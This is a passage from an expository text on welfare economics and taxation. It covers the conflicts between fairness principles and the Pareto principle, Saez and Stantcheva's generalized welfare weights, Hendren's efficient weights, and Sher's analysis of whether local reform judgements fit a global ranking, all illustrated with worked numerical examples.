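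Advisers who start from an objective face a similar choice, because they must pick an objective and a measure of well-being. The plain sum and the concave sum ranked the wasteful transfer differently, and the maximin rule led to equal incomes under one measure of well-being and an equal charge under another. Conflict among principles is therefore a reason to state priorities openly, but not to prefer objectives to principles.

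Although the principles conflict, none of the rules in the comparison of taxes takes more from the poorer person than from the richer one when incomes are fixed, and equal sacrifice can never do so if the utility function is concave. If the finance ministry proposed to collect 12 from the person who earns 20 and 8 from the person who earns 80, an adviser could reject the plan without first deciding between Smith, Mill and the utilitarians.

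## Do principles conflict with what everyone prefers?

An adviser who works from principles may have to reject a policy that everyone affected prefers. Suppose a town with two residents requires its council to hold a public hearing before setting a tax. This year's hearing will cost each resident 1, and both know it will not change the tax, so both would rather skip it. The rule still requires the hearing, but skipping it is better by weak Pareto. Two theorems show that such conflicts are hard to avoid, and the earlier one concerns personal liberty.

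### The liberal paradox

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, imagined a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
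|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

A liberal thinks that what people read is their own business. Sen turned this into a condition on the social ranking, that if two outcomes differ only in whether a certain person reads the book, the ranking should follow that person's preference. The paradox then takes three steps:

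1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business, and Prude prefers that nobody does. So "nobody reads" is better than "Prude reads".
2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, and Lewd prefers to read it. So "Lewd reads" is better than "nobody reads".
3. Both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads". So, by weak Pareto, "Prude reads" is better than "Lewd reads".

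The three judgements form a cycle, like Condorcet's majorities, so every outcome is worse than some other. More generally, Sen's theorem shows that if a rule for social rankings respects weak Pareto and gives just two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each, some combination of individual preferences will make the ranking cycle.

The cycle arises only because each reader cares more about what the other reads than about what they read themselves. One could block it by ignoring such meddlesome preferences, much as Rawls gave no value to enjoyment that depends on an injustice, but that would itself limit the Pareto principle, under which every preference counts, whatever it is about.

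### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) extend the conflict from liberty to every value other than welfare. They prove that if a function for scoring states of the world depends on anything besides individuals' utilities, and satisfies a continuity condition, then in some cases it will rank one state above another that everyone strictly prefers.

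The hearing example shows how this happens. Suppose the council's score is the sum of residents' utilities, minus 0.5 if it sets a tax without a hearing. As before, each resident's utility is the square root of their income.

| State | Incomes | Sum of utilities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 15 and 75 | 12.53 | 12.53 |
| No hearing, same incomes | 15 and 75 | 12.53 | 12.03 |
| No hearing, cost returned | 16 and 76 | 12.72 | 12.22 |

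Both residents prefer the last state to the first, but the first has the higher score. The general proof uses the same three states:

1. If the score depends on something besides utilities, there must be two states, x and y, that give everyone the same utility but have different scores. Let x be the one with the higher score.
2. Let z be the same as y, except that everyone has a little more of some good that they all want, such as money. Everyone is better off in z than in y. Since x and y give everyone the same utility, everyone is also better off in z than in x.
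3. By continuity, a small enough addition of the good changes the score only slightly. So z, like y, still scores lower than x.
4. Everyone prefers z to x, yet x has the higher score. This violates weak Pareto.

The continuity condition is open to question. The council could rank policies by the sum of utilities and let hearings matter only when two sums are exactly equal. If one policy makes everyone better off, its sum is higher, so this ranking never violates weak Pareto. The ranking is discontinuous because a policy with a hearing ranks above an otherwise identical policy without one, but ranks below it if the second policy gives anyone even one extra cent. In *Conundrums for nonconsequentialists*, Weymark (2017) explains that someone who rejects continuity can count values other than welfare and keep weak Pareto, but still has to give up Pareto indifference. Few people who care about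 fair procedure would accept it only as a tie-breaker.

### Two ways to read the conflict

Kaplow and Shavell keep the Pareto principle and conclude that only welfare should count in its own right, a position they defend at length in *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002). In a later reply to critics (2004), they reject, among other views, the ideas that rewards should depend on merit, that punishment should fit the crime and that horizontal equity should influence tax policy.

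Welfarists do not have to ignore fairness completely. If the residents enjoy being heard, a hearing raises their utility, and a welfarist counts that. But if the residents stopped caring about hearings, a welfarist would no longer see any value in them.

Sen drew the opposite lesson, that one should not insist on the Pareto principle in every case. This is easier to accept when utility has an ugly source, such as Weymark's example of the pleasure a sadist gets from torturing someone. Pareto indifference rules out considering such motives.

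The theorem cannot settle which of them is right, since it shows only that the premises conflict. Kaplow and Shavell can fairly ask who benefits from a hearing that nobody wants. But the size of the loss also matters, and the conflict that the theorem guarantees may be over a very small gain. In the example, the score stops favouring the hearing once skipping it would save each resident about 2.8. An adviser who gives fairness limited weight would impose only limited losses on everyone for its sake, but one who always puts fairness first might have to accept a loss of any size, which is much harder to defend.

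### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Philippe Mongin (2015) questions the Pareto principle on different grounds. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, an essay he wrote in 1997, he argues that a shared preference does not bind an adviser if people hold it for conflicting reasons.

In his example, an international organisation would pay for a bridge from a poor country to a richer and more modern neighbour. Everyone in the poor country wants the bridge, but for different reasons. One group wants it because they expect it to bring in foreign products and techniques that will end a traditional way of life they consider backward. The others treasure that way of life but think the country is too small to interest foreign businesses, so they expect the bridge only to add a little convenience.

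Some invented numbers show what their agreement depends on. Let the value of having no bridge be zero for both groups.

| | Chance of an influx | Value if there is an influx | Value if there is none | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernisers | 80% | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Traditionalists | 10% | −10 | 5 | 3.5 |

If both groups put the chance at 45%, halfway between their estimates, the bridge would be worth 4.5 to the modernisers and −1.75 to the traditionalists, and they would no longer agree. Mongin thinks the organisation should not base its case for the bridge on such agreement, though he does not say it should refuse to build. Both groups reason correctly from their own beliefs and values, so his objection does not assume that anyone is irrational.

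Mongin shows that agreement about probabilities can mislead. This is a problem for the natural repair, which is to apply the Pareto principle only when people agree about both the probabilities and the values. In his example, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, then put it back without showing the other. An observer asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will assume that the other drew a black one and answer "odd". Someone who drew a black ball will answer "even", because the total is probably zero. If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white. The total is then two, which is even, so the observer should reject their shared answer. The two people would also change their minds if they heard each other's answers.

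Sen's two readers also agree for conflicting reasons. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a passage in which Prude thinks it less dangerous to read the book than to let Lewd read it, while Lewd wants the book to corrupt Prude. If weak Pareto applied only when people had the same reasons for their shared preference, the third step of the paradox would fail and there would be no cycle. But the residents who want to skip the hearing both want to save money and agree on how much they would save. Mongin's argument therefore weakens Sen's paradox much more than it weakens Kaplow and Shavell's theorem.

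### Facts that policies cannot change

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment on Kaplow and Shavell's article, accept the theorem but deny that it establishes welfarism as social choice theorists define it. The theorem shows that in a single society, where each person has a fixed utility function, the ranking of policies must depend only on utilities. Welfarism in the formal sense also requires that lists of utilities be ranked the same way whatever utility functions people have. Establishing this requires a further independence condition, that if two combinations of utility functions assign the same utilities to a pair of policies, society must rank the pair the same way in both cases.

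Kaplow and Shavell describe the gap in terms of different societies. Suppose two towns face the same choice. Policy A gives the poorer resident a utility of 3 and the richer one 9, and policy B gives them 4 and 7. In the first town, the poorer resident gambled away a fortune, and the adviser weights both people equally, so A scores 12 and B scores 11. In the second town, the poorer resident is poor because of illness, and the adviser multiplies that person's utility by three, so A scores 18 and B scores 19. The weights depend on the past, so the method is not welfarist in the formal sense. But it satisfies the Pareto principle in both towns, because each score rises whenever everyone's utility does.

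Kaplow and Shavell agree with this but consider it irrelevant to their purpose. Someone who thinks punishment should fit the crime would prefer a legal system in which it does to one in which it doesn't, even if both produced the same utilities in the same society. Kaplow and Shavell say all the fairness principles they have in mind work like this. They say they also find the further assumptions compelling.

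The two sides are mostly talking about different principles. The cause of someone's poverty is the same whichever tax the council chooses, so that cause can affect the weights without conflicting with Pareto. Whether the council holds a hearing depends on the policy, so giving the hearing independent value does conflict with Pareto. Horizontal equity has the same problem, because only some taxes treat equals equally. Fleurbaey and Maniquet can build fairness into their measure of well-being and remain Paretian because they settle what is fair before they compare any policies.

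### A cycle from fair transfers

Weymark compares several theorems in which a plausible principle conflicts with unanimity, and finds that many share a structure. One of them, by Marc Fleurbaey and Alain Trannoy, uses a mildly egalitarian principle. Under this principle, if one person has at least as much of every good as another, and more of some, moving some goods to the person with less is an improvement as long as the giver still has at least as much of everything as the recipient.

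This principle leads to a cycle if people have different tastes. Suppose Ann gets 3 units of utility from a fish and 1 from a loaf of bread, and Ben gets 1 from a fish and 3 from a loaf.

| State | Ann has | Ben has | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 fish | 7 fish | 6 | 7 |
| Q | 3 fish | 6 fish | 9 | 6 |
| R | 1 fish, 3 loaves | 1 fish, 2 loaves | 6 | 7 |
| S | 2 fish, 3 loaves | 2 loaves | 9 | 6 |

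Q is better than P because Ben gives Ann a fish and still has more. P and R are equally good by Pareto indifference, since each person has the same utility in both. R is better than S because Ann gives Ben a fish and still has at least as much of everything. S and Q are equally good, again by Pareto indifference. So Q is better than P, which is as good as R, which is better than S, which is as good as Q.

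The cycle does not rely on continuity or on comparing Ann's utility with Ben's. The utility numbers only represent which bundles each person finds equally good. Judging by their goods, Ann seems worse off in the first two states and Ben in the last two, even though everyone is indifferent between P and R and between Q and S.

Weymark describes three ways out of such conflicts. An adviser can let non-welfare information affect only how rankings differ between sets of utility functions, as Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang suggest. An adviser can also reject one of the conflicting principles, or restrict its scope. Applying the transfer principle only to people with the same preferences removes the cycle, and Piacquadio's equal-preference transfer has this restriction. Weymark finds none of the solutions fully satisfactory but thinks they may be the best available. In the fish example, restricting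 the scope seems right, because the principle is convincing mainly when having more of everything is a good sign of being better off. But the restriction leaves an adviser with less to say about people with different tastes, whom most tax policy affects.

### Rules that people can waive

Kaplow and Shavell's proof starts from two states with different scores, so their theorem does not apply directly to an adviser who only applies rules and does not score or rank states. But the town's rule still requires the council to hold a hearing that neither resident wants, and the adviser should be able to explain why.

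The easiest defence is that the rule protects the residents, and they can waive it. Many rights work this way. A patient can consent to an operation, and a creditor can forgive a debt. If both residents tell the council to skip the hearing, the council wrongs nobody by skipping it, and the adviser no longer has to recommend something that everyone dislikes.

A waiver requires more than a preference. If both residents want to skip the hearing but nobody has asked them, the rule still applies. The rule therefore still conflicts with the Pareto principle, but this conflict is easier to defend. Officials can be wrong about what people prefer, they have an interest in believing that nobody wants to be heard, and they can usually ask without much effort.

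Prude and Lewd could also waive their rights by agreeing that Prude will read the book and Lewd will not. Both prefer this to Lewd reading it. The passage in Crooked Timber treats their shared preference as such an agreement, which makes the result look less illiberal than Sen claimed. But the agreement would be hard to enforce. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather leave it unread, so somebody would have to check that Prude was reading it. A liberal might reasonably object more to this supervision than to Lewd reading the book, even though both Prude and Lewd like that outcome less.

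Other rules cannot be waived. Paul Samuelson, in a passage Mongin quotes, observed that the law does not let people sell themselves to consume more now. A person who agrees to such a sale may be desperate or may regret it later, and a court cannot easily tell a free choice from a forced one. An adviser can defend a ban on these grounds but has to accept that it will sometimes stop a sale that everyone involved really wants.

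### Rights as permitted moves

Sen modelled a right as control over part of the social ranking. In *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, Sugden says he is one of several critics, including Nozick, who think Sen's theorem rests on a misleading account of liberty. In 1992 Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura developed an alternative, in which a right is a permitted move in a "game form". A game form lists the moves open to each player and the outcome of every combination of moves. It contains no preferences or ranking of the outcomes.

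An example close to one of theirs shows the difference. Two colleagues each own a white shirt and a blue one. The first colleague ranks the possible outcomes as follows, from best to worst:

1. Both wear white.
2. Both wear blue.
3. The first wears blue and the second wears white.
4. The first wears white and the second wears blue.

The first colleague does not know what the second will wear and chooses blue to avoid the worst outcome. The second arrives in white. The first would have preferred that both wear white, an outcome that differs from the actual one only in the first colleague's own shirt. Under Sen's condition, both wearing white is therefore socially better, and a society that respected the first colleague's right would not have chosen the actual outcome. But both colleagues exercised their right to choose their own shirts, and nobody interfered with either choice.

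This approach suits an adviser who works from principles. Like side constraints, permitted moves limit what other people may do without ranking the results. They also allow waivers, because a game form can include a move that releases someone else from a duty.

The approach avoids the cycle in Sen's example but not the conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book. Whatever the other does, Prude would rather not read it and Lewd would rather read it. If both do as they like, only Lewd reads it, yet both would prefer that only Prude did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has a best move whatever the other does, but these moves together lead to an outcome that both like less than another. An adviser who lets both people choose has to accept that this can happen. That seems tolerable for books, but less so if both people lose something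 important, such as their savings. The game form does not determine which moves to permit, so the adviser needs a separate argument for leaving reading to individuals and making taxes compulsory.

### Three demands on a social evaluation

Sher reads the results of Sen and of Kaplow and Shavell as showing that a way of evaluating policies cannot meet three demands at once:

- **Independent moral values:** it reflects moral considerations that people's preferences do not capture, and these can vary between policies independently of preferences.
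- **A Pareto condition:** it satisfies some version of the Pareto principle.
- **A global objective:** its judgements are consistent with an objective that ranks all the options as better or worse.

The demands for a Pareto condition, independent moral values and a global objective conflict without further assumptions if the condition is Pareto indifference. If it is weak Pareto, they conflict given mild assumptions such as continuity. Economists usually take the global objective for granted, so the conflict appears to lie between the other two. Kaplow and Shavell give up independent moral values, and Sen gives up the claim that the Pareto principle always holds. Advisers who rely only on permitted moves do without the global objective, and they do not claim that one outcome is better than another. Economists who judge small tax changes by welfare weights also do without a global objective,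 but they still call some changes improvements.

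## How can reforms be judged by welfare weights without a social objective?

To call a tax change an improvement, an economist has to compare one person's gain with another's loss. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (2016), Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva do this by giving each person a generalized welfare weight, g, the value of an extra dollar to that person at the current policy. If the poorer of two people has a weight of 2 and the richer has a weight of 1, a dollar for the poorer person counts as much as two dollars for the richer. Only the ratio matters, so weights of 20 and 10 would give the same advice.

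Standard tax theory also uses weights, but it derives them from a social objective. The economist chooses a function of everyone's utility, and a person's weight is how much that function rises when they receive another dollar. If the function is the plain utilitarian sum, the weight is the person's marginal utility. Saez and Stantcheva instead choose the weights directly. They write that "there is no social welfare objective primitive", meaning that their approach doesn't start from an objective. It includes the standard weights as a special case.

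Weights chosen this way can depend on things that do not affect utility, such as family background. They can also ignore things that do affect it, such as a taste for leisure, if society sees no reason to compensate people for them. The tax office may be unable to observe some of these characteristics, so if the tax depends only on income, the economist averages the weights of everyone at each income level.

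### Testing a small reform

Suppose two people would earn 20 and 80 if untaxed, and the state taxes their earnings at 19%. As in the earlier example, a tax rate of t multiplies each person's earnings by √(1 − t), so they now earn 18 and 72. The government considers raising the rate by one percentage point and sharing the extra revenue equally.

If earnings did not change, the poorer person would pay 0.18 more and the richer 0.72 more, or 0.90 in total. But both will work slightly less, which reduces revenue by about 0.11. That leaves 0.79, so each person receives about 0.40. The poorer person ends up 0.22 better off and the richer 0.32 worse off.

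To test the reform, the economist multiplies each person's net tax increase by their weight and adds the results. The reform is desirable if the total is negative:

g₁ΔT₁ + g₂ΔT₂ + … < 0

With weights of 2 for the poorer person and 1 for the richer, the total is 2 × (−0.22) + 0.32 = −0.12, so the reform passes. With equal weights it fails. It breaks even when the poorer person's weight is about 1.5 times the richer person's. At the exact break-even ratio, neither the reform nor the opposite reform, a cut in the rate, would be an improvement. A tax is locally optimal only if the weighted total is zero for every small budget-neutral reform.

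### Why responses affect revenue but not utility

The test includes the revenue the state loses when people work less, but it seems to ignore how working less affects the people themselves. The envelope theorem justifies leaving this out, because when someone has already made the best choice for themselves, a small change in that choice makes almost no difference to their utility.

In the example, the richer person responds to the reform by earning about 0.44 less. At the old tax rate, they would have kept 81% of that, or 0.36. But they also avoid the effort of earning it, which at the margin is worth 0.36 to them too. If it were worth less, they would already have been working more. The two amounts cancel, but the state loses the 19% it would have collected.

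This reasoning requires that people choose well for themselves and that their choices not affect others directly. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a paper on taxing people who delegate decisions to AI agents, examines cases where the choice made is not the best one for the person. In those cases, the response to a reform changes the person's utility directly, even in a purely utilitarian calculation. An economist can still use generalized weights but has to add a term for the mistake.

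### The formula for the best tax rate

The same test yields a formula for the best marginal tax rate, T′, at any income. Suppose the government slightly raises the marginal rate in a narrow band of incomes. Everyone above the band pays the same extra amount, because each of them earns the dollars in the band too. People inside the band keep less of each extra dollar and so earn less. The proof in Saez and Stantcheva's online appendix compares three effects for each extra dollar that people above the band pay:

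- The state can return the dollar to the whole population in equal shares, where it has an average weight of 1.
- The state loses a·e·T′/(1 − T′) because people in the band earn less. Here e is the elasticity of earnings, the percentage by which earnings rise when people keep 1% more of each extra dollar, and a measures how many people are near the band compared with the number above it.
- The people above the band lose a dollar, which counts as G. This is their average weight divided by the average weight of the whole population.

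At the optimum, the revenue that remains is worth exactly what the taxpayers lose, so 1 − a·e·T′/(1 − T′) = G. Rearranging gives

T′ = (1 − G)/(1 − G + a·e).

Suppose a = 1.5, which means that people above a given high income earn three times that income on average, and e = 0.25. If society gives no weight to top earners' consumption, G = 0 and the best top rate is 73%. If it gives them half the average weight, G = 0.5 and the best top rate is 57%.

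An adviser who sets G at zero but thinks the elasticity is 0.5 will also recommend 57%. Two advisers can therefore agree on a rate even though one cares more about top earners and the other expects them to respond more strongly. The formula helps show where they disagree, but Sher argues that it does not separate facts from values as neatly as it seems. It assumes that a lump-sum payment does not change how much people work. Since all three inputs can change with the tax, they have to be measured at the optimum.

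### Which weights to choose

Saez and Stantcheva show how to express several moral views as weights:

| Weights | A person counts for more if they |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | have a higher marginal utility |
| Libertarian | have paid more tax |
| Poverty alleviation | are below the poverty line |
| Counterfactual | would be out of work even without taxes and transfers |
| Equality of opportunity | come from a disadvantaged background |

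In the earlier example with fixed incomes of 20 and 80 and a state that needs 20, the best tax makes the weights equal. Utilitarian weights again lead to equal incomes after tax, and libertarian weights lead to an equal charge of 10 each. An intermediate weight might fall as c − αT rises, where c is income after tax, T is the tax paid, and α measures how much taxes matter. If α = 1, the richer person pays 25 and the poorer receives 5.

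The libertarian weights hardly capture Nozick's view. Under these weights, taking another dollar from someone counts as a greater loss if they have already paid a lot of tax, whereas Nozick's side constraints forbid taking it.

Poverty weights count only gains to people below the poverty line, and they measure those gains by the people's own preferences. Economists had earlier studied the tax that minimises the poverty gap, the amount of money needed to bring everyone up to the line. If even the least productive people work, that objective leads to a subsidy on their earnings, because it counts their extra income but ignores their extra effort. Both they and the treasury could be better off if they worked less. Poverty weights avoid this result and usually lead to high marginal tax rates below the line. But if the government wants instead to reduce the number of poor people and puts all the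 weight on those exactly at the line, this again leads to an earnings subsidy.

Counterfactual weights depend on what a person would have done under a different policy. In Saez and Stantcheva's model, everyone who works earns 1, but people differ in their disutility of work, measured in the same units as earnings. Suppose taxes and lost benefits leave a worker only 0.6 better off than a non-worker. Someone with a disutility of 0.8 will stay at home, but would have worked without taxes and transfers. Saez and Stantcheva call these people "free loaders" and give them a weight of zero. People whose disutility is above 1 would not have worked under either policy, and they keep their full weight.

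If three in ten non-workers are in the first group, the average weight on non-workers is 30% lower than it would be under utilitarianism. Stronger responses to taxes then lower the best transfer because they reduce tax revenue and also increase the number of people with no weight. The weights reflect a common opinion about welfare benefits, but they jump from zero for a person whose effort cost is 0.99 to full weight for a person whose effort cost is 1.01.

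Weights for equality of opportunity favour people from disadvantaged backgrounds. The tax office cannot observe how much a person's background helped them, but it can use income as a rough guide. Saez and Stantcheva use American data on social mobility and count a background as disadvantaged if the parents' income was below the median. They assume an elasticity of 0.5 and compare the results with utilitarian ones based on logarithmic utility.

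| Income percentile | Share above it from disadvantaged backgrounds | G, equality of opportunity | Best marginal rate | G, utilitarian | Best marginal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 37.3% | 0.746 | 45% | 0.574 | 58% |
| 90th | 23.6% | 0.472 | 34% | 0.255 | 42% |
| 99th | 17.0% | 0.340 | 46% | 0.077 | 54% |
| 99.9th | 16.5% | 0.330 | 47% | 0.016 | 56% |

The utilitarian weight on the very rich is close to zero because another dollar adds very little to their utility. The equality-of-opportunity weight levels off at about a third because people from poorer families are almost as common above the 99.9th percentile as above the 99th.

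Horizontal equity is harder to express as a weight. Suppose the government could tax tall and short people at different rates. Saez and Stantcheva put all the weight on whichever group pays the higher rate. If the rates start out equal, the weights have to depend on which group a reform would harm, and not only on the current situation as in the basic method. With this extension, unequal rates are acceptable only if they benefit the group that pays more. This can happen if the other group responds so strongly to taxes that lowering its rate brings in more revenue.

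### What survey respondents thought

An economist could also take the weights from public opinion. In December 2012, Saez and Stantcheva surveyed about 1,100 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Respondents saw pairs of families and said which deserved a $1,000 tax break more, or whether both deserved it equally.

In one pair of families, the first earned $50,000 and paid $14,000 in tax, while the second earned $40,000 and paid $5,000. A utilitarian would favour the second, which had $1,000 less after tax, but only 12% of respondents did, while 49% favoured the first. In another pair, the first family earned $50,000 and paid $11,000 in tax, while the second earned $40,000 and paid $10,000. A libertarian who looks only at tax paid would favour the first, but 63% of respondents favoured the second and 8% the first. Many respondents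 evidently cared about both after-tax income and taxes.

Other questions described people with the same income and tax:

- One person loved spending money and the other was frugal. About 74% thought this irrelevant, 22% favoured the frugal person and 4% the spender, whom a utilitarian would favour.
- One person worked 60 hours a week at $10 an hour and the other worked 20 hours at $30. About 54% thought both equally deserving, 43% favoured the one who worked longer and 3% the other.

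Respondents also ranked four people who received the same benefits. Most (57.5%) gave first place to a disabled person who could not work, and 37.3% gave it to an unemployed person looking for a job. Only about 5% gave it to either of the other two, who were not looking for work.

Saez and Stantcheva then estimated α from respondents' choices between randomly paired families. If nobody responded to taxes, the weight described earlier would imply a constant marginal rate of 1/(1 + α). The estimates implied a rate of 73% for the full sample, 85% for respondents who called themselves liberal, and 57% for conservatives.

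These rates are much less reliable than the qualitative answers. Leaving out families with incomes of $500,000 or more lowers the implied rate from 73% to 61%, so the result depends heavily on which families respondents saw. Mechanical Turk workers also may not represent the public. The survey is good evidence that many people's views are not purely utilitarian, but it would be a poor basis for setting a tax rate.

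### Starting from the existing tax

Saez and Stantcheva defend their method partly on the grounds that it resembles real policy debates. In the first version of their paper, from 2013, they point out that governments do not explicitly maximise a function of utilities. The US Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimate how a proposed reform would affect revenue and who would gain or lose. Political parties then disagree about how much those gains and losses matter. The method also requires less information, because an economist can judge a reform by knowing only the weights and people's responses under the current tax, whereas finding the best tax requires knowing them at the optimum.

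This is a good reason for economists to study reforms, but it does not show that they do not need a social objective. Someone with a social objective can also judge small reforms, using the weights the objective implies.

In *On the theory of tax reform* (1976), Martin Feldstein distinguished reforming a tax system from designing one from scratch, and urged caution about changing laws that people have relied on. In Saez and Stantcheva's basic method, existing law matters only because it determines people's current situations, and therefore their welfare weights.

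The 2013 version comes closer to Feldstein's concern by allowing losses to count for more than gains. Suppose a dollar lost counts 1.5 times as much as a dollar gained. In the example with the 19% tax, raising the rate is now an improvement only if the poorer person's weight is more than about 2.2 times the richer person's. Cutting it is an improvement only if the ratio of their weights is below about 1. Between these values, the government should leave the rate alone. A range of taxes can then be locally optimal, which protects people's expectations but also existing taxes that are unfair.

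### Fairness and the Pareto principle

Saez and Stantcheva's main reason is that the weights can express ideas of fairness while respecting the Pareto principle, at least locally. Suppose a small, affordable reform would make everyone better off. Everyone's net tax would then fall, so the weighted total of the changes would be negative, as long as no weight is negative and some are positive. The reform would therefore pass the test, and the current tax could not be a local optimum.

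The method avoids the conflict that Kaplow and Shavell found because, as Sher points out, it has no global objective.

The guarantee covers only small reforms. In one of Saez and Stantcheva's examples, society wants to redistribute income that comes from luck but not from effort. If taxes are low, people work hard, so most income comes from effort and low taxes seem fair. High taxes can seem fair too, because people work less under them and luck accounts for more of the remaining income. Both tax levels can therefore be locally optimal, even though everyone might be better off under the low one. The method can't be used to recommend moving from one to the other, because that reform would be too large.

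### Weights inferred from existing taxes

*Efficient Welfare Weights* (Hendren 2019) sets the weight at each income equal to what it costs the government to make people there one dollar better off through the income tax, without asking who is more deserving. The cost differs from a dollar because people change their behavior in response to taxes. Using all 2012 US tax returns and existing estimates of elasticities, Hendren estimates that a $1 tax cut for high earners costs about $0.65, because they earn more and pay tax on the extra income. Giving $1 to low earners by expanding a tax credit for workers costs about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to receive more of the credit.

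The justification for Hendren's weights is a more realistic version of the Kaldor-Hicks test. Suppose a public project is worth $100 to poor people and costs rich people $150. The original test rejects it, because the gainers could not fully compensate the losers with direct payments. With Hendren's weights, the gain counts as $115 and the loss as $97.50, so the project passes. If the government raised taxes on the poor by enough to take back their $100 gain, it would collect $115. It could then make up the rich's $150 loss through tax cuts that reduce revenue by only $97.50, leaving $17.50.

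Hendren's weights are also the ones that would make the current income tax optimal, so an adviser cannot use them to show that the tax itself is unfair. In the two-person example, they give the poorer person about 1.5 times the richer person's weight, the ratio at which changing the tax rate makes no difference. An adviser who thinks the poorer person should count three times as much would raise the rate. Hendren claims that this adviser can still use the lower ratio to judge other policies, because the tax system could turn a policy that passes into a gain for everyone.

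That claim depends on the government actually changing taxes to compensate the losers. If it does not, the poor may bear a loss that the adviser considers three times as serious as the gain to the rich. Hendren's version improves on Kaldor and Hicks by making the compensation feasible, but the losers are still worse off if they do not receive it. Compensation through the income tax can also miss people whose losses are unusually large for their income. And the weights are accurate only for small changes, because the cost of helping each group changes as taxes do.

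### The local welfare function

In the appendix, Saez and Stantcheva do write down a function that their method maximises locally. If T is the current tax and T* is another tax near it, the function is

W(T* | T) = g₁(T)U₁(T*) + g₂(T)U₂(T*) + …

U(T*) is a person's utility, measured in dollars, under an alternative tax T*, and g(T) is their weight under the current tax T. The economist compares alternatives by the weighted sum of utilities, keeping the weights fixed at their current values. For any given T, this sum is an ordinary social welfare function. The current tax is a local optimum if no nearby tax that balances the budget gives a higher sum.

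Suppose incomes are again fixed at 20 and 80, the state needs 20, and each person's weight equals the tax they pay. If they now pay 4 and 16, their weights are 4 and 16, so moving a dollar of tax from the richer person to the poorer adds 12 to W. If these weights were held fixed for large reforms, W would be highest when the poorer person paid the whole 20. But the weights change with the taxes, and once each person pays 10, their weights are equal and there is no reason to go further. If the poorer person did pay the whole 20, the weights would be 20 and 0, and a new function with those weights would rise if tax were moved back to the richer person.

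Saez and Stantcheva hold the weights fixed for each comparison and update them after each reform. They warn that if the weights could change inside the function being maximised, a reform could raise the score by increasing people's weights while slightly lowering everyone's utility. An adviser who recommends a series of reforms therefore uses a new function at every step, and Sher shows that no global ranking agrees with all of the steps unless the weights are structurally utilitarian.

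## When can local judgements not be extended to a global ranking?

Sher compares welfare weights to the slopes of a hill. A surveyor who knows the slope at every point can recover the hill's shape by walking over it and adding up the rises and falls. Welfare weights show which small changes to a tax are improvements, so it is natural to add up the small changes to compare taxes that differ greatly.

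Local judgements can be extended to a global ranking only if they fit together, just as slopes marked on a map must fit a single landscape. Suppose a map shows level ground in the east-west direction, and a northward slope that is zero at the western edge and increases by one metre per kilometre with each kilometre east. A walker starts at the south-west corner and goes one kilometre east on level ground, then one kilometre north, climbing one metre. The walker then returns one kilometre west and one kilometre south, both on level ground. According to the map, the walker is back at the start but one metre higher. No landscape can have all these slopes, although each is possible by itself.

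Weights that come from a social welfare function are the slopes of that function. Saez and Stantcheva choose their weights directly, so there may be no social welfare function with those slopes.

### From small steps to distant policies

For Sher, comparisons of distant policies are already implicit in the local ones. Two principles bring them out. Both concern a path, meaning a family of tax policies that leads smoothly from one policy to another:

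- **Global improvement:** if every small step along the path passes the welfare-weight test, the policy at the end is better than the policy at the start.
- **Global indifference:** if every small step exactly breaks even, the two policies are equally good.

At each step, the economist uses the weights that apply at the policy reached so far. For a utilitarian, both principles are obviously true, because the weighted total measures how fast the sum of utilities is changing, and a sum that rises all the way along a path is higher at the end. For other weights, Sher adopts the principles by analogy with the utilitarian case, which is also how Saez and Stantcheva justify their own test.

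A defender of the weights could accept the test for small steps and still reject the principles. But every actual reform has some size, so without something like the first principle, the test would never show that one tax policy is better than another.

The principles imply a limited form of the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent all along a path, each step produces no net gain or loss whatever the weights are, so the policies at the two ends are equally good. If everyone gains all along a path and all weights are positive, the policy at the end is better. The ordinary Pareto principle is stronger because it applies even when no such path connects the two policies.

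### Four tax policies

A case adapted from Sher's libertarian example shows how the comparisons can conflict. A population consists of two equal-sized groups, A and B, which the tax office can tell apart. Everyone has the same abilities and tastes. Earning an income of z takes effort worth z²/2, so a person's utility, measured in money, is consumption minus z²/2.

For someone who earns z, the last unit of income takes effort worth z and leaves 1 − t after tax, where t is the marginal tax rate. People therefore earn 1 − t, which is 1 if the rate is zero and nothing if it is 100%. A lump-sum tax or grant doesn't affect how much they earn.

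Each person's weight is 1 plus the tax they pay, which is a simple version of the libertarian weights. The table compares four policies. Each cell gives the figure for a member of A, then for a member of B.

| Policy | Marginal rates | Incomes | Taxes paid | Utilities | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 100%, 0% | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1, 1.5 |
| P2 | 100%, 0% | 0, 1 | 0.1, 0.4 | −0.1, 0.1 | 1.1, 1.4 |
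| P3 | 0%, 100% | 1, 0 | 0.6, −0.1 | −0.1, 0.1 | 1.6, 0.9 |
| P4 | 0%, 100% | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1 |

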